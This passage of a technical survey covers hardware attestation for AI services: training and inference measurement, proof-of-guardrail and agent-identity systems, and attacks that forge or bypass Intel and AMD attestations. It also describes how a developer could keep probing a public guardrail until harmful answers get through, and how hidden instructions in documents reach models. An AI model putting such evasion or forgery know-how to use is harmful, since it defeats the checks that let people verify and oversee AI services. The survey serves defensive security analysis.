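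A large dataset stays on a disk that the operator controls. If the TEE hashed it once at the start, the operator could swap records before training reached them, so the TEE instead measures each record as it reads it. Training usually draws records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different value each time. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, whose value does not depend on order:

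MSH = h(d₁‖1) × h(d₂‖2) × … × h(dₙ‖n) mod q

Here dᵢ is the i-th record, h turns a record and its index into a number, and q is a 2048-bit prime. Multiplication gives the same product in any order. The index prevents the operator from swapping records, for example by answering a request for record 5 with record 9 and a request for record 9 with record 5. The product would then contain h(d₉‖5) and no longer match the expected value. The method works only when the program reads every record exactly once. For partial reads, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, which takes more computation per record.

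The table shows how much time measurement and attestation added. In the first four rows, the data stayed on disk.

| Operation | Without attestation | With attestation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Calculating a data distribution | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |
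| Answering one prompt with Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| A session of 50 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report lower percentages, including less than 11% for common operations, because they divide the added time by the new total. By that method, a single prompt that takes three times as long has an overhead of 66%. Hashing the 15 gigabytes of weights takes most of the extra time for a prompt, but a session needs to do this only once. The company can also reuse a distribution attestation every time it uses the same dataset.

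These figures exclude the overhead of the TEE itself, because the comparison runs also took place inside one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the overhead of confidential GPU inference at under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter one.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that a company fine-tune on ordinary machines and record commitments to blocks of the computation, and that a TEE later recompute a sample of those blocks. Training stays fast because it runs outside the TEE, but the sample may not include any falsified blocks. If the company falsified 1% of the blocks and the TEE checked 100 at random, it would miss all the false ones about 37% of the time.

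Moving to confidential virtual machines can also make the measurements less trustworthy. *LAMINATOR* uses separate enclaves for data, training, testing and inference. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) points out that separating these operations in confidential virtual machines would take one machine for each. If the operations share a machine, a fault in any of its software may affect the measurements.

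### What the formal check shows

Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a tool that searches every run of an abstract protocol for one that breaks a stated rule. The attacker in their model controls the network, the disk and the hypervisor. Tamarin proved that the security rules hold for four versions of the protocol, which differ in whether data is in memory or on disk and whether outputs are public or private. In the model, the attacker never learns a signing key, and the verifier never accepts a report whose inputs, output or program differ from those in the TEE.

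This result concerns the order and content of the messages. The Tamarin model assumes that the cryptography is perfect, that Intel's components and the measuring program work correctly, and that the GPU is already securely paired with the virtual machine. It represents training and testing as a single abstract function, so Tamarin could not find a bug in the real code that computes accuracy.

The result is also weaker evidence against forgery than it may appear. A real verifier sees only what arrives over the network, but the published rules let the verifier accept a quote only if the honest quoting enclave has also created a matching internal record. Under these rules, the verifier never receives a quote from any other source, so the proof of authenticity follows largely from this requirement.

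The Tamarin model also simplifies training on data from disk by reading records in numerical order, while real training usually reads them in random order. Two orderings of the same records have the same multiset hash but may produce different weights, so the proof that equal hashes imply equal outputs doesn't extend to ordinary training.

### Guardrails, agents and decisions

Many services surround a model with a guardrail, a program that screens prompts and answers for harmful or false content, but customers cannot see whether it runs. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for proving that it does. An open-source program containing the guardrail starts inside the TEE, where the hardware measures it. The developer then loads a private agent, which the hardware does not measure, and the program passes the agent's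 messages and tool calls through the guardrail. The TEE signs the program's measurement and a hash of the prompt and response. Users can calculate the expected measurement from the public code.

Jin and colleagues tested this on Nitro Enclaves with the open-source agent OpenClaw and two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a fact-checking tool. Running in the TEE made the guardrails and responses 25% to 38% slower. Creating an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a typical small one that could run OpenClaw without a TEE. In 210 trials, the checks caught every change to the guardrail's code, the attestation or the response.

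Jin and colleagues nevertheless warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard caught only 54% of unsafe content. Because the guardrail's code is public, a malicious developer can also keep testing against it until harmful responses get through. The attestation would still be valid because the guardrail ran.

In these experiments, both the agent's model, GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard ran on outside services, so the TEE could attest the code that called Llama Guard but not the model that answered. A public demonstration on Telegram also left the prompt out of the signed data, so a user could not prove which question an attested "No" answered.

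*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) addresses another gap, which is that the agent itself is not measured. Its system, Omega, combines measurements of the agent, its model, its prompts and any adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model) into one attested identity. This would distinguish an honest service from one with the same weights but instructed to favour a sponsor's drugs. Starting a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent took about 18 seconds, so Omega runs many agents in one machine and measures only the parts that change.

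Attestation can also document a single decision. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a system for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency keeps the model and scoring rules secret so that applicants cannot tailor their applications to them, but it publishes a signed list of their approved hashes. For each application, the TEE signs a bundle containing hashes of the original file, the cleaned text and the full model input, as well as the output, its hash and the time. If an applicant appeals, an auditor can check that the agency used the approved model and rules and that nobody changed the score afterwards.

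The cleaning step, which removes hidden instructions to the model, happens outside the TEE. The signed bundle contains hashes of the original and cleaned texts but no hardware evidence that the second came from the first, so the auditor has to repeat the cleaning to check it. Bicakci also notes that an agency that controls its own list of approved hashes has a conflict of interest, and that attestation cannot show whether the model or the scoring rules are fair. The paper describes a design and reports no measurements of its overhead.

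### Threats left out of scope

All these systems rely on the hardware to keep its signing keys secret and measure programs correctly. Their designers also set aside other threats, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use:

- Attestable Audits: Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that merely block the service. They leave open the risk that users extract the model through prompts, and their published protocols omit protection against replayed messages.
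- *LAMINATOR*: Duddu and colleagues leave the theft of attestation keys to hardware makers. They disregard side-channel leaks of the model and data because their aim is to make claims reliable, not to keep secrets.
- *PAL\*M*: Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude attacks that block the service and physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connection or swapping the GPU. They treat side-channel defences as a separate problem.
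- Proof-of-guardrail: Jin and colleagues trust Amazon to measure the code and protect the keys. They let users decide whether to trust outside services, and they do not hide conversations from the developer.
- Omega: Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks, side channels and attacks that block the service, as well as any compromise of a component after its measurement.
- Grant evaluation: Bicakci makes no formal exclusions but accepts several remaining risks, including side channels, forgery by states with detailed knowledge of the processor, and new ways to hide instructions in a document.

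Excluding physical attacks matters because the company making the claim may own the server. Schnabl and colleagues consider physical attackers, but rely on the processor's memory encryption to stop them.

If the hardware works as intended, the attestations support these conclusions:

| Property | What the TEE measures | What a valid signature establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Audit or test score | The model, the test data and the score, with the test code where the auditor supplies it | The measured program obtained this score for this model on this test |
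| Data distribution | The dataset and the calculated distribution | The program calculated this distribution from this dataset |
| Training | The data, architecture, settings and resulting model | The program produced these weights from these inputs |
| Fine-tuning or quantisation | The old and new models, the settings and any added data | The program derived the new model from the old one |
| Source of an answer | The model, prompt and answer, with the history for a chat session | This model gave this answer to this prompt |
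| Use of a guardrail | The program containing the guardrail, the response and, in the full design, the prompt | The response came from a program that applies this guardrail |
| Agent identity | The agent, model, prompts and adapters | The platform loaded this combination of components |
| Grant evaluation | The model, scoring rules, input and output | The approved model and rules produced this output from this input |

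## Can a hardware attestation be forged?

Researchers have forged Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP attestations that pass verification. The published Intel forgeries required physical access to a server and cheap equipment. On AMD machines, control of the server's software was enough, because of a series of flaws that AMD has been patching one at a time.

A forger can steal a signing key and then write false reports on any computer. A forger without the key can instead cause genuine hardware to sign a false measurement of what it has loaded. Other attacks alter or spy on a program after the hardware has measured it, so they involve no forgery and the report stays accurate.

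### Opening the server

The PC version of Intel's SGX encrypted up to 512 megabytes of memory, using a method that hid repeated values and detected when someone had put back old data. Server chips had to encrypt as much as a terabyte, and Chuang, Seto and colleagues point out in *TEE.fail* that their designs gave up both protections. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so someone watching the memory traffic can see when a value repeats, even though they can't decrypt it directly.

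Two attacks on SGX exploited the weaker encryption in 2025. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the motherboard. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, passively observed memory traffic and recovered secrets from repeated ciphertexts. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirected memory accesses, which let the attacker read and change protected data. Intel (2025) acknowledges that either method can expose the keys that sign SGX attestations. Both attacks worked on third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory, but not on the DDR5 memory in newer machines. Cost also seemed to be a barrier, since earlier research had priced such equipment at about $170,000.

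TEE.fail removed both obstacles in October 2025. Chuang and colleagues built a DDR5 interposer for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tools that a hobbyist would own. They used it to extract the key that certifies an Intel server's quoting enclave, the small program that signs quotes. Intel's verification gave this server the status "UpToDate", so it had no missing patches. The attack also requires control of the server's operating system, which the server's operator already has.

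With that key, Chuang and colleagues could sign any SGX or TDX report without using a TEE. The hospital's checks described earlier would all succeed, even if the report came from a machine where the company ran a cheaper model and read every prompt.

The result on AMD was narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptographic library, while it ran in a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor, the newest generation tested. These were not the keys that sign AMD's attestation reports. AMD's ciphertext hiding feature did not prevent the attack because it stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, while an interposer reads the memory connection directly. If a service signed its model's answers in software, as Duddu and colleagues suggested, someone who stole the signing key could forge evidence by signing answers that the model never gave.

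Chuang and colleagues also attacked systems in use. BuilderNet, which helps assemble blocks of transactions on Ethereum, relies on TDX and handles millions of dollars a month. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of customers without detection. In Secret, a network that runs private programs on a blockchain, every validator's enclave holds the same master key, so breaking into one machine exposed the whole network. A hospital that accepts a quote from any genuine Intel processor would face a similar problem, because a forger needs the key of only one such processor and can buy a server to get it.

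*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker can forge an attestation without stealing a key. The paper's interposer costs $159 in parts when built in batches of ten, takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's full speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. After one brief visit to install the device, the attacker works entirely through software.

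DDRop exploits memory that lacks freshness, the guarantee that a read returns the latest data. Its attack device drops selected writes, so the processor later decrypts the old contents without detecting that they are out of date. On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to give a virtual machine with a backdoor the measurement of a legitimate one. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. The device can also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD, but they forged the report on Intel.

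### A GPU report from another computer

For a large model, the company also has to present a report from an NVIDIA GPU. Chuang and colleagues found that they could take an attestation from a GPU in a different computer and use it as if the GPU were their own, without breaking a GPU. They demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software under TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running workloads without any TEE protection.

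The weakness is in the connection between the two reports. The hospital relies on the virtual machine's check of the GPU because the main processor's quote attests to the program that performs the check. If the quote is false, the program may not be genuine either. The borrowed GPU report is genuine, but it doesn't tie the GPU to the server that presents the report.

A GPU report therefore adds little protection against someone who can forge the quote, even though the hospital now holds valid signatures from two manufacturers. Checking both reports together, as Intel's service does, would not expose the substitution if each report is valid and neither shows which machine the other came from.

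### Forging AMD reports through software

SEV-SNP depends on a separate security processor on the AMD chip. This processor sets up the protection when the server starts, measures each virtual machine and signs the attestation reports. It also fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. If an attacker can corrupt the table, the hypervisor may be able to change memory it should never touch, including the stored measurements.

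AMD tells customers that with SEV-SNP they don't have to trust the hypervisor or the UEFI, the firmware that starts the server. Researchers at ETH Zurich have repeatedly shown that a host who controls this software can get past SEV-SNP. The Hacker News (October 2025) reported RMPocalypse, the researchers' first attack on the reverse map table (RMP), which SEV-SNP uses to track who owns each page of memory. The attack needed only a single write to the table.

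In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde attacked the connections inside the chip. The security processor did not check that its writes reached memory. Malicious firmware could redirect them, leaving the table unprotected even though start-up appeared to succeed. The host could then forge attestation reports. It could also read and change the memory of a customer's virtual machine by switching on debugging.

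Schlüter and colleagues tested Fabricked on one Zen 5 processor. They had no suitable motherboard for Zen 3 or Zen 4, and they chose not to try the attack on rented cloud machines, partly because faulty firmware might have ruined them. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the flaw as affecting some Zen 5 products, but lists fixes for processors back to Zen 3. AMD rated the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10. That score is based on damage to a virtual machine's integrity but no loss of confidentiality, although Schlüter and colleagues reported that the attack could also read the victim's memory.

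Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde's *BREAKFAST*, published in May 2026, showed that the host could redirect some of the security processor's writes into the chip's internal controls, which the host is not allowed to change directly. The researchers used this to disable a memory check and then gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one. The forgery worked every time on both Zen 4 and Zen 5, and replacing the measurement took about a millisecond. According to the researchers' own summary, XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026), AMD accepted that the attack was within its threat model. AMD (2026) gave the more serious of the two flaws involved a severity score of 8.5.

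Another attack, Mior, followed in November 2026. It also misdirects the security processor during start-up, but to a device the attacker controls, such as a graphics card. The researchers believe that the security processor checks its work by reading the values back, and the card can return the expected values. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attack gave access to a protected virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, a malicious virtual machine produced attestation reports that described a harmless one. The team tested only a Zen 5 chip but considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected.

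XCA's *Mior* (2026) calls this a software-only attack, which is fair in that nobody has to open the server. The attack does need a suitable device, such as a GPU, but a server that runs large models usually has one already. The flaw is separate from Fabricked, so fixing one does not fix the other.

Schlüter and colleagues first considered both Intel and AMD, then concentrated on AMD because its published documentation and source code made the analysis possible. Intel's equivalent checks are proprietary and undocumented. The choice of AMD is therefore not evidence that Intel's chips resist this kind of attack better. BREAKFAST leaves open whether similar flaws exist on Intel or Arm processors.

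### True reports about compromised machines

*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) found that a hypervisor could compromise a confidential virtual machine, without altering its attestation, by disturbing how an AMD processor keeps track of its place in a running program. The attack works when two threads share a processor core (simultaneous multithreading, or hyperthreading). The security of AMD's SEV-SNP depended on a host-controlled thread being unable to alter the state of a protected thread on the same core.

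Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues recovered a private encryption key, logged in without the correct password, and gained administrator powers in two ways. A report made when the machine started would still be accurate about the software that loaded. The hospital would be wrong only if it assumed that this software was still running unchanged.

The researchers list Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* excludes the company's first two lines of server processors, which predate SEV-SNP. It rates the flaw 3.2 (low) on one version of the standard severity scale and 4.6 (medium) on a newer version. These ratings seem mild for a flaw that allowed the complete takeover of a virtual machine. Theobald (2026), in *StackWarp*, an article from the researchers' institute, stresses that exposure depends on whether a server has hyperthreading switched on.

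*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a side-channel attack that lets the host of an Intel TDX machine recover the prompts sent to a language model. Before the model can read a prompt, a program called a tokeniser looks up its words and word fragments in a table. The host could observe which parts of memory the tokeniser used and reconstruct the text without decrypting the memory. The tokeniser runs on the main processor before the model runs, so protection on the GPU doesn't prevent the attack. All three generations of Xeon tested were vulnerable.

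The hospital could therefore hold an authentic report for exactly the right program and model while the server's operator read its patients' details. In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel and companies that rely on confidential computing for private AI, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Intel's threat model excludes this kind of leak, so in practice software developers have to fix it. The researchers built a tokeniser for Llama 3.2 whose memory accesses look the same for any text, and found the extra time acceptable. Since the tokeniser is part of the program in the TEE, a hospital could check the published code for this protection and then use the measurement to confirm that the service runs that code.

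AMD has a comparable problem in Skyfall, which was disclosed alongside Mior and lets a malicious hypervisor recover data that a virtual machine has left in the processor's cache. The Hacker News reports that researchers from ETH Zurich and Google recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. They had modified the machine's software to pause at a convenient moment, but they say an attacker could use an existing technique instead. According to *SKYFALL*, the same weakness exposed decrypted copies of AMD's microcode, the low-level code that controls the processor.

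### Who is supposed to stop a physical attack?

Intel and AMD say their server TEEs were never meant to withstand attacks like TEE.fail. Intel cites a 2021 publication in which it explained that its memory encryption gives limited secrecy against an attacker with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel's response to the new attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), keeps that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

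Chuang and colleagues reply that many customers use TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator. The manufacturers expect the operator to keep intruders away from the hardware, while some blockchain networks let anyone join from anywhere with a machine that presents a valid attestation. Schneier (2025) goes further in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, saying physical access is exactly what secure enclaves should protect against. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that the attacker could be a data-centre technician, someone who tampers with the server during delivery, or an authority that compels the operator to give access.

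The manufacturers stated this limit in advance in their documents, but it means the protection doesn't cover the party that an attested AI service is supposed to constrain. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it has a reason to substitute a cheaper model and permission to open the machine. Its TDX quote may be enough to show the hospital that no outsider changed the software, but it is poor evidence that the company didn't.

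Renting a server from a large cloud provider makes forgery harder, since the company cannot then attach an interposer to it. However, the company could still buy another Intel server, extract its key and send forged quotes from there. The cloud provider's physical security therefore helps the hospital only if the hospital can tell that a quote came from one of the provider's machines.

Virani's tiers allow for a successful hardware attack, whereas Krishnan and colleagues place such attacks outside the usual threat model. Virani's assumption is safer when the company controls the server or the hospital accepts any genuine chip. Krishnan and colleagues have a better case when the server is patched and sits in a data centre that the company can't enter, provided that the hospital checks where the evidence comes from and trusts the data centre's staff.

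### Patches and the window before them

AMD has responded to each of the software attacks with updates. The table covers the main server processors but not the embedded versions, some of which received fixes later.

| Attack | Effect | Processors tested or affected | AMD's fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Alters a running virtual machine | Zen 1 to Zen 5, according to the researchers | Microcode from July 2025 |
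| Fabricked | Forges reports, and reads and alters memory | Tested on Zen 5 | Firmware, November and December 2025 |
| BREAKFAST | Forges reports, and reads and alters memory | Tested on Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Firmware, November and December 2025 |
| Mior | Forges reports, and reads and alters memory | Tested on Zen 5 | Security firmware in August 2026, with platform firmware planned for December |
| Skyfall | Leaks data | Tested on EPYC server processors | Microcode in August 2026, with platform firmware planned for November |

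The dates show when AMD released the fixes or planned to, mostly to server makers, who then have to pass the firmware on to their customers. A fix protects the hospital only if the hospital's verifier requires it, because a dishonest operator has no other reason to install it. AMD's attestation reports include version numbers so that a verifier can check for fixes. For Fabricked, AMD lists the lowest safe version for each line of processors, and a verifier can reject reports that show an older one.

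The same check has become harder for BREAKFAST. In September 2026, AMD removed the version values and other indicators of the fix from its advisory, without giving a reason there. The firmware packages that fix BREAKFAST have the same names as those that fix Fabricked, but AMD doesn't say that a report showing the Fabricked fix also confirms the BREAKFAST fix.

Even a strict verifier can't guard against a flaw that nobody has disclosed. The researchers told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, and the first server fix came in late November. For at least those three months, anyone who had found the flaw independently could have forged a report that looked fully up to date. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the same chips, so such periods will probably recur.

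A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key. After the TEE.fail team built a bot that issued fake attestations with a genuine Intel key, Intel added the key to its revocation lists. This only protects verifiers that download the new list. Intel noted that the sample verifier supplied with the bot would still accept the fakes because it used a stored copy of the old list. Revocation also depends on discovering the theft, and a company using a stolen key to deceive its customers would not publicise it as the researchers did.

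### Checking where the processor is

After TEE.fail, some operators of blockchain systems began to check whether a machine is in a secure data centre, which Chuang and colleagues call location or cloud verification. A stricter version is an allowlist of processors that somebody has confirmed to be in physically secure places. The verifier refuses every other chip, even if it is genuine and fully patched. Intel similarly suggests that the owner of a platform can state which platform certificates it holds, so that a customer can recognise its machines during attestation.

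An allowlist would stop the company from extracting a key from a server it bought and passing off quotes forged with that key as coming from the cloud. It would not stop a technician at the listed data centre from extracting a key there, or help if someone had extracted a processor's key before the machine arrived, for example during delivery. It also would not protect against attacks such as Fabricked, which need only control of the host's software. The hospital would still have to trust whoever compiles the list and whoever guards the building, although that may be easier than trusting the company that sells the model.

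The secure connection may also be vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that Muhammad Usama Sardar and colleagues tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and that none prevented an attacker from diverting the client to another machine.

### Changing the memory encryption

Better memory encryption would address the cause of the physical attacks. TEE.fail relies on repeated ciphertexts, so encrypting the same data differently each time would remove the pattern the attacker uses. DDRop relies on old data that still decrypts correctly, so the processor would also have to check that it had received the latest version. The PC version of SGX offered such protections for a small amount of memory, but Chuang and colleagues say that extending them to large servers needs more research.

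Owners of current machines can't expect to get this change through an update. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that new microcode cannot alter the memory encryption engine in existing processors. Intel recommended an optional mode against Battering RAM that adds cryptographic integrity checks and is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and some later ones. The mode helps against attacks that redirect memory accesses. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that it would also stop DDRop from switching on debugging in someone else's virtual machine, but an attacker could still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine.

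Moving from SGX to TDX does not solve the problem either. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel plans to replace SGX with TDX. But both TEE.fail and DDRop produced false TDX reports, and on the machines that Chuang and colleagues studied, SGX and TDX attestations depended on the same Intel-signed component to certify their keys.

Manufacturers can sometimes make a physical attack harder even when they have not promised to defend against it. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor. AMD considered the attack outside the SEV-SNP threat model but released firmware fixes, starting in December 2025. AMD could reduce this weakness in firmware, whereas the memory encryption that TEE.fail exploits is built into the chip.

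## What can a genuine attestation leave out?

Even when the processor works as designed and nobody has stolen its keys, an attestation covers only what the hardware measured, usually at startup. It can leave out files the operator supplies later, attacks on the running program, faults in the program itself, and anything running elsewhere on the server. The most detailed public record of such gaps comes from WhatsApp.

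WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them. Its owner, Meta, wanted to add AI features such as summaries of unread messages, which often need models too large for a phone. Meta's Private Processing system sends the messages to confidential virtual machines on AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs. Before sending them, the phone checks an attestation, and it sends nothing if the check fails. Like the company in the hospital example, Meta runs the machines that are supposed to keep the messages from it, and it promises that even its own engineers cannot read them.

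Before launch, Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses. Six consultants worked on the review in February 2025, with full access to the source code and to working machines. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reported 28 issues, eight of high severity.

### Four gaps in the phone's check

The phone accepts any measurement that comes with a signature from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, confirming that the measurement is in a transparency log. It does not hold a list of approved programs. An attacker could have passed the phone's check in at least four ways.

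One omission involved configuration files. When a protected machine started, the server's operator gave it a disk of settings and certificates, which the hardware did not measure. One file on the disk set environment variables, named values that programs read when they start, and some of these can make a program load extra code. A Meta engineer with access to the host could have added code that copied every message, while users believed that only the published software was running. The hardware still doesn't measure the file, but Meta's measured software now accepts only a fixed set of variables and limits their values to 50 characters, without the symbols an attacker would need.

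The measurement also omitted ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. These tables can contain small programs that the operating system runs during start-up, and here the hypervisor supplied them. Hess and colleagues made a table for a nonexistent device, and its program wrote a value of their choice into the protected machine's memory. The attestation would still have matched the approved software, and a user would have believed that the operator could not touch that memory. Meta fixed this with a new bootloader that compares the tables with an expected hash. That hash is part of the measurement, so the operator cannot change it without changing the attestation.

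The phone also required a minimum patch level for AMD's firmware, but it took the level from the attestation report, which the firmware fills in. An attacker who controlled old, vulnerable firmware could have made it falsely report the latest version, and the user would have believed that the machine had all its patches. AMD's security processor derives its signing key from both the chip's secret and the firmware's version numbers. Firmware can derive the keys for its own level and older ones, but not for newer ones, and AMD's certificate for each key states the level. The phone already received this certificate but didn't compare its level with the one in the report, a check it now makes. The check is unreliable if an attacker has compromised the security processor's own bootloader, as researchers have done on Zen 3 chips, because that can expose the keys for future levels too.

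Finally, the attestation included a hash of the server's public key but no nonce, a random number from the phone that would show the report was new. A copied report was useless without the matching private key. But someone who broke into a protected machine once and stole that key could have used an ordinary computer to show the old report to any number of phones, and each user would have believed they were connected to a protected machine. The server now includes a random number from the phone's connection request in every report, and the phone checks that it matches.

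### What Meta fixed, and what it left

Hess and colleagues went back to check the repairs between April and August 2025. The table shows the results.

| Severity | Resolved | Partly resolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Informational | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 8 |

Two other resolved issues also involved checks that gave less assurance than they seemed to. The protected machines turned on the GPU's confidential mode but never verified its attestation, so a device posing as a GPU could have recorded the messages. And when Hess and colleagues altered a file that should have matched the transparency log, the verification program reported an error, but the main service started anyway.

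A low severity rating doesn't always mean a small risk. Hess and colleagues warned that the tokeniser might leak messages through its memory accesses, but they did not test for the leak and rated it informational. Meta left the issue unresolved. Hornetz and colleagues later recovered prompts this way on Intel machines, as described above.

Another security company, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days reviewing the same service in the first half of 2025. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) listed 21 findings in *Security and Privacy Assessment*. Meta fixed 16, left one low-risk finding unfixed because of planned development, and accepted the risk of the other four. Both teams found the problem with patch levels, but NCC Group also found that the hypervisor could give a protected machine extra network connections, through which messages could leave. Meta fixed this. heise online's *Writing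 Help*, which compares the two reviews, credits only Trail of Bits with finding the configuration and GPU faults. It also shows that both reports were public when WhatsApp released its AI writing assistant.

The reviewers disagreed about how much old software matters. The phone originally accepted any image (the complete software of a virtual machine) that had ever been in the log, even after someone had found a security hole in it. Bakos Lang and colleagues put this among their three most notable findings, while Hess and colleagues rated it informational. The first assessment seems more accurate, because a known hole in an approved image can give a dishonest operator much the same access as injected code.

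In the October 2026 version of *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), Meta claims to measure and log every security-critical file a machine loads from outside. Phones store minimum patch levels and check the nonce, and the bootloader checks the ACPI tables. Approved images expire after some weeks and models after some months. Meta can withdraw a bad image sooner through a signed revocation list, which it publishes every three hours. The protected machines get the time from a source the host cannot alter, so an operator can't revive an expired image by turning back the clock. This is Meta's own account, and the system has changed since the 2025 reviews.

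### What happens after the measurement

All the repairs so far concern what a machine loads and what the phone connects to. An attacker can also wait until the approved program is running and then send it an input that exploits a bug, for example by overwriting part of its memory. As with StackWarp, the launch measurement stays the same.

Huang, Kao and colleagues, in *EXIA*, a system they presented in 2026, respond by measuring the inputs as well. Their reasoning is that attacks which corrupt memory begin with a write that the user did not intend. A component with higher privileges than the application, also inside the TEE, receives each input, adds it to a running measurement and only then passes it on. At the end, the user gets the answer together with

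EIM = M(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where the e's are the external inputs in order and M is a hashing function. The user calculates the same value from the inputs they meant to send. If the two differ, something else reached the program and the user should reject the answer. An attacker who takes over the application still cannot erase the evidence, because the measurement is outside the application's reach.

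Huang and colleagues built versions for AMD SEV-SNP and for Penglai, a TEE for the open RISC-V processor design. Training a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters took 0.47% longer. For two small image classifiers, the overhead was 0.4% to 5.9% for training and 0.5% to 18.3% for inference, depending on the model and how many inputs it processed at once.

The method works only if the verifier knows all the inputs. That is realistic for training on a public dataset, or for a hospital with a machine to itself. It isn't realistic for Private Processing, where one machine serves many people who cannot see each other's messages. The method also won't detect a harmful input that the user meant to send. If a patient's letter contains hidden instructions to the model, the measurements will still match, because the hospital did send the letter. Huang and colleagues exclude side channels and physical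 attacks, and they assume that their measuring component has no exploitable bugs.

Meta has moved some of the measuring from hardware to software. The hardware now measures a base system, which then measures and loads the application in a container, a restricted environment within the same virtual machine. This lets Meta update the two parts separately. Hess and colleagues, who saw an early plan for the change, warned that an application that escaped its container and took over the base system could report false measurements of itself. Meta makes such an escape harder by isolating the containers and loading them only once, at start-up. But evidence about the application now depends on the base system measuring it correctly, because the hardware's signature directly covers only the base system.

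### From a hash to readable code

Even if nothing goes wrong after launch, the hospital has only a hash of a compiled program, which doesn't reveal what the program does. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source code gets a bit-for-bit identical file, and so the same hash. A reader can then study the source code and know that the attested program was compiled from it.

WhatsApp's images were not reproducible, which was one of the two high-severity issues that Meta only partly resolved. The images combined public packages with programs Meta had compiled itself, and a developer had built the bootloader by hand. Hess and colleagues describe how an engineer could have sabotaged the bootloader with a small change. It was supposed to compare all 32 bytes of a file's hash with the expected value, but the engineer could have made it compare only the first four. Every normal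 test would still pass, but finding a malicious file that matched would take about 2³² (four billion) attempts instead of an impossible 2²⁵⁶. The altered bootloader would have had a correct measurement and a proper entry in the log, and Hess and colleagues thought it very unlikely that anyone would ever notice.

Meta now builds the images automatically from recorded sources and uses more open-source software, which makes sabotage harder to hide from its own staff. When the review ended, outsiders still could not rebuild the complete image, so they could not rely on reading the source code alone.

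Without a transparency log, Meta could prepare a special image for a few targets and then delete it. The log lets the phone reject any image that Meta has not put on record, and lets researchers look for entries that should not be there. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, says that a log stops an operator from hiding a malicious build but doesn't guarantee that anyone inspected it. A hash is meaningful only when it can be matched to something like an audit or public code.

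Inspection can also come too late. Meta releases its programs to eligible researchers, but it may hold some back, typically for up to 90 days, while it and its suppliers deal with undisclosed security flaws. Images expire after a few weeks, so a withheld one could process messages and go out of use before any outside researcher received a copy.

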